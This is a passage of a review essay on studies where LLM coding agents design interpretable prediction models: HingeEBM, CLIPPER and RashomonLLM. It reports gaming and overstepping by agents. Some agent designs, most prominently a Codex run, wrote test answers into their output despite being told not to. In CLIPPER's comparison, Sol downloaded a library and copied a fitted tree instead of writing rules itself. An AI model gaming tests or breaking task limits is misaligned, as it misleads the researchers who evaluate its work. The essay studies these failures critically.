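Existing methods showed a trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions on tables, had the best accuracy rank, 0.16 (lower is better), but a readability of only 0.17. Ordinary linear regression had the highest readability among existing methods, 0.69, and the most readable of these methods had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, which Claude Code designed, had a rank of 0.19 and a readability of 0.71. These ranks don't refute Rudin's claim about accuracy, because a model that is slightly less accurate than the others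 on every table gets the same rank as one that is much less accurate.

The prompt told the agent not to write the test answers into the printed text, but some designs included them anyway, most prominently in the run that used Codex at its highest effort setting. These designs scored well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. After excluding designs with a suspicious gap, Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores, though dropping the designs whose scores differ most would raise almost any correlation. They suggest putting the tests behind an interface so that the agent never sees the questions. HingeEBM's 0.71 comes from the held-out tests, so answers written into the text don't explain it.

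### When the printed equation is not the model

HingeEBM's printed text does not fully describe its model. HingeEBM first fits a bent line for each feature. If a lot of variation remains, it trains an EBM on what is left and adds the result as a correction. The printed text leaves out this correction and replaces each bent line with a single slope.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on data where the effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. HingeEBM prints, with rounded coefficients,

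$$y=1.97x_0+0.52x_1+1.54x_2-0.12.$$

This works well for positive $x_2$. But when $x_2$ rises from −2 to −1, the equation adds 1.54, while the rule behind the data adds only 0.3. The unprinted part of the model captures the bend, so the change in the model's actual prediction should be much closer to 0.3. An agent that trusted the text would overstate the effect about fivefold. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", which does not describe how HingeEBM works.

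The printed equation is therefore a surrogate, the kind of imitation Rudin warned about, and the readability score is calculated as if the equation were the model itself. The same is true of several of the ten designs that Singh and colleagues highlight.

| Design | Accuracy rank | Readability | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Bent lines plus an unprinted EBM |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | One curve per feature plus an unprinted random forest |
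| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Boosted trees, with a simpler imitation for display |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | A sum of selected simple terms |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 0.73 | Linear regression on up to eight features |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | A decision tree with four endpoints |

A fourth design, DualPathSparseSymbolic, also predicts with a blend of complicated models but prints a short equation. The description of DistilledTreeBlendAtlas doesn't make clear whether it does the same. The other five designs rank between 0.48 and 0.62, which still improves on the most readable existing methods, but by much less than HingeEBM seems to.

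The readability tests may miss the problem because they use artificial data, much of it simple enough that HingeEBM's correction never switches on. The correction can switch on in the messier tables used to evaluate accuracy. The readability score could therefore describe HingeEBM without its correction, while the accuracy score describes it with the correction. Measuring the accuracy of the printed equations themselves on the 65 tables would be an easy way to check, but Singh and colleagues don't report this.

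When GPT-5.4 answered the questions, HingeEBM scored 50% and TabPFN's score fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

### Do these models improve data analysis?

BLADE is a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Singh and colleagues had four agents analyze the datasets with a package of ten of the new designs and with standard tools, then compared the results. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' version and scored it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

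| Agent | Standard tools | New designs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Recommending any package might improve an analysis, so the researchers also ran controls that kept the prompt's wording but named an existing package, either imodels or interpretML. With these prompts, the two Copilot agents' scores changed by −2.4% to +3.4%, and Codex's rose by just under 3%. The new package's content therefore seems to matter, at least for the weaker agents.

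The choice of judge is a weakness. The coding agents had refined the designs until GPT-4o could read their output easily, and GPT-4o then graded the analyses that quoted this output. The controls don't rule out that GPT-4o favored that style. A higher score also doesn't mean that a finding is real. On data about contests between groups of monkeys, the new designs led agents to report the direction of effect for specific variables instead of only whether a result was significant, and completeness rose by 2.7 points for both Codex and Claude Code. But a question about such contests failed both of Rewolinski and colleagues' sanity checks.

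### Rules that a language model writes one at a time

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) avoid the gap between the printed and the working model, because the text the language model writes is the code that makes the prediction. Their system, CLIPPER, builds a classifier in rounds:

1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 training examples, favouring those that the existing rules explain badly.
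2. A language model writes one rule as a short Python function. In some versions it can first test draft conditions on all the training data, or receive hints listing the best single condition for each feature.
3. Ordinary code scores the rule on every training example. If the rule covers positive examples with total weight $p$ and negative ones with total weight $q$, its own weight in the classifier is
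$$\alpha=\frac12\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1}{2n},$$
where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the rule is too weak, the code rejects it and adjusts the default answer instead.
4. The code lowers the weight of positive examples that the rule covers, raises the weight of negative ones, and starts the next round.

To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds the weights of the matching rules to the default. No language model takes part at this stage.

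On US census data, one rule predicted an income above $50,000 for married people aged at least 30 who worked at least 40 hours a week and had an education level of at least 13 on the census's scale. The language model had first tried the rule without the age condition. Adding it cut $q$ from 0.021 to 0.016 and left $p$ at 0.141. With 250 training examples, the rule's weight is about 1.04. The next round multiplies the weights of the positive examples the rule covers by 0.35 and of the negative examples it covers by 2.8.

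Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with general coding agents on seven tables, using 250 training examples and three random samples of each. They based CLIPPER on SLIPPER, an older algorithm that finds its rules by a fixed search.

| System | Language model | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Sol | 22.9% |
| Claude Code | Opus 5 | 23.0% |
| CLIPPER | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.5% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 23.6% |
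| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.0% |
| SLIPPER | None | 24.3% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.8% |
| Claude Code | Haiku 4.5 | 28.1% |

CLIPPER cost about $0.04 per classifier, compared with $0.39 to $1.02 for the agents using Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Terra, another OpenAI model. Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, did much better inside CLIPPER than as a general agent.

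Sol's error was at first even lower, at 20.7%, because it had taken a shortcut. In 10 of 24 runs it downloaded a machine-learning library, and in one of those it fitted a decision tree and copied out the splits as if/then rules. Its error rose to 22.9% when the researchers forbade this. The shortcut spoiled their experiment because they wanted to know how well language models write rules. But a bank that only wanted an accurate, readable classifier might prefer the copied tree. Unlike the recited test answers in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the copied rules accurately state what the classifier does.

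Background knowledge helped CLIPPER. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in eight tables with codes, its average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Using prior beliefs is safer here than in a narrative about someone else's model, because a program scores every rule on the training data before accepting it.

CLIPPER's advantage over older methods is less clear than the comparison with SLIPPER suggests. With hints, it beat SLIPPER at eight of nine training sizes and lost at the largest, 2,000 examples. But across all eight tables at 250 examples, its error was 22.5%, no better than that of two methods that don't need a language model. Adding 15 one-question trees together gave an error of 22.4%, and RuleFit, which combines rules with a linear model, gave 22.2%. The study includes no black box such as a large tree ensemble, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using readable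 rules.

Kumar and colleagues measured readability only by counting rules. The median classifier had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version and training size, but one version produced a classifier with 74. Each rule may be easy to follow, but a reader still has to add up the weights of every rule that matches.

### Does explaining a prediction make it more accurate?

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, goes further and argues that a model can become more accurate by explaining itself. The system, RashomonLLM, uses GPT-4o in three roles. One copy reads labelled examples, with a random fifth of the features hidden, and writes an explanation of the patterns it finds. A second predicts outcomes from that explanation, and a third uses the errors to revise it. The system repeats this many times with differently worded prompts and keeps the claims that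 appear in more than half of the resulting explanations. Li reports that RashomonLLM is more accurate than existing methods at predicting bank customers' departures, transplant patients' survival and clicks on live streams.

Li defines a faithful explanation as one close to the true relationship between features and outcomes in the data, rather than to how a model works. In an artificial test, GPT-4o predicted credit scores generated by a simple formula. Its typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the correct explanation. The explanations improved accuracy because they described how the scores arise, so an accurate description of a bad model would not have helped.

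A program applying the formula would make no error, so the 0.81 means that either the explanation left something out or GPT-4o did not follow it exactly. If GPT-4o did not follow it exactly, the written explanation would differ from the working model, as it does in HingeEBM.

Li proves that better explanations limit the loss of accuracy. If an explanation $E$ implies a distribution $Q_E$ for the data, the true distribution is $P$, and no single error costs more than $B$, then the best model for $Q_E$ is worse than the best possible model by at most

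$$2B\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_E)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The bound runs from good explanations to good predictions. To go the other way, and infer a faithful explanation from accurate predictions, Li has to assume that a badly unfaithful explanation never predicts well by accident.

That assumption is doubtful for correlated features such as income and home value. An explanation based on home value can predict defaults well even if only income matters. Another theorem states that RashomonLLM can recover every explanation in the target set, but it assumes that some run ends arbitrarily close to each of them, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Since GPT-4o writes all the explanations, a majority vote can preserve a mistake that the copies of GPT-4o share.
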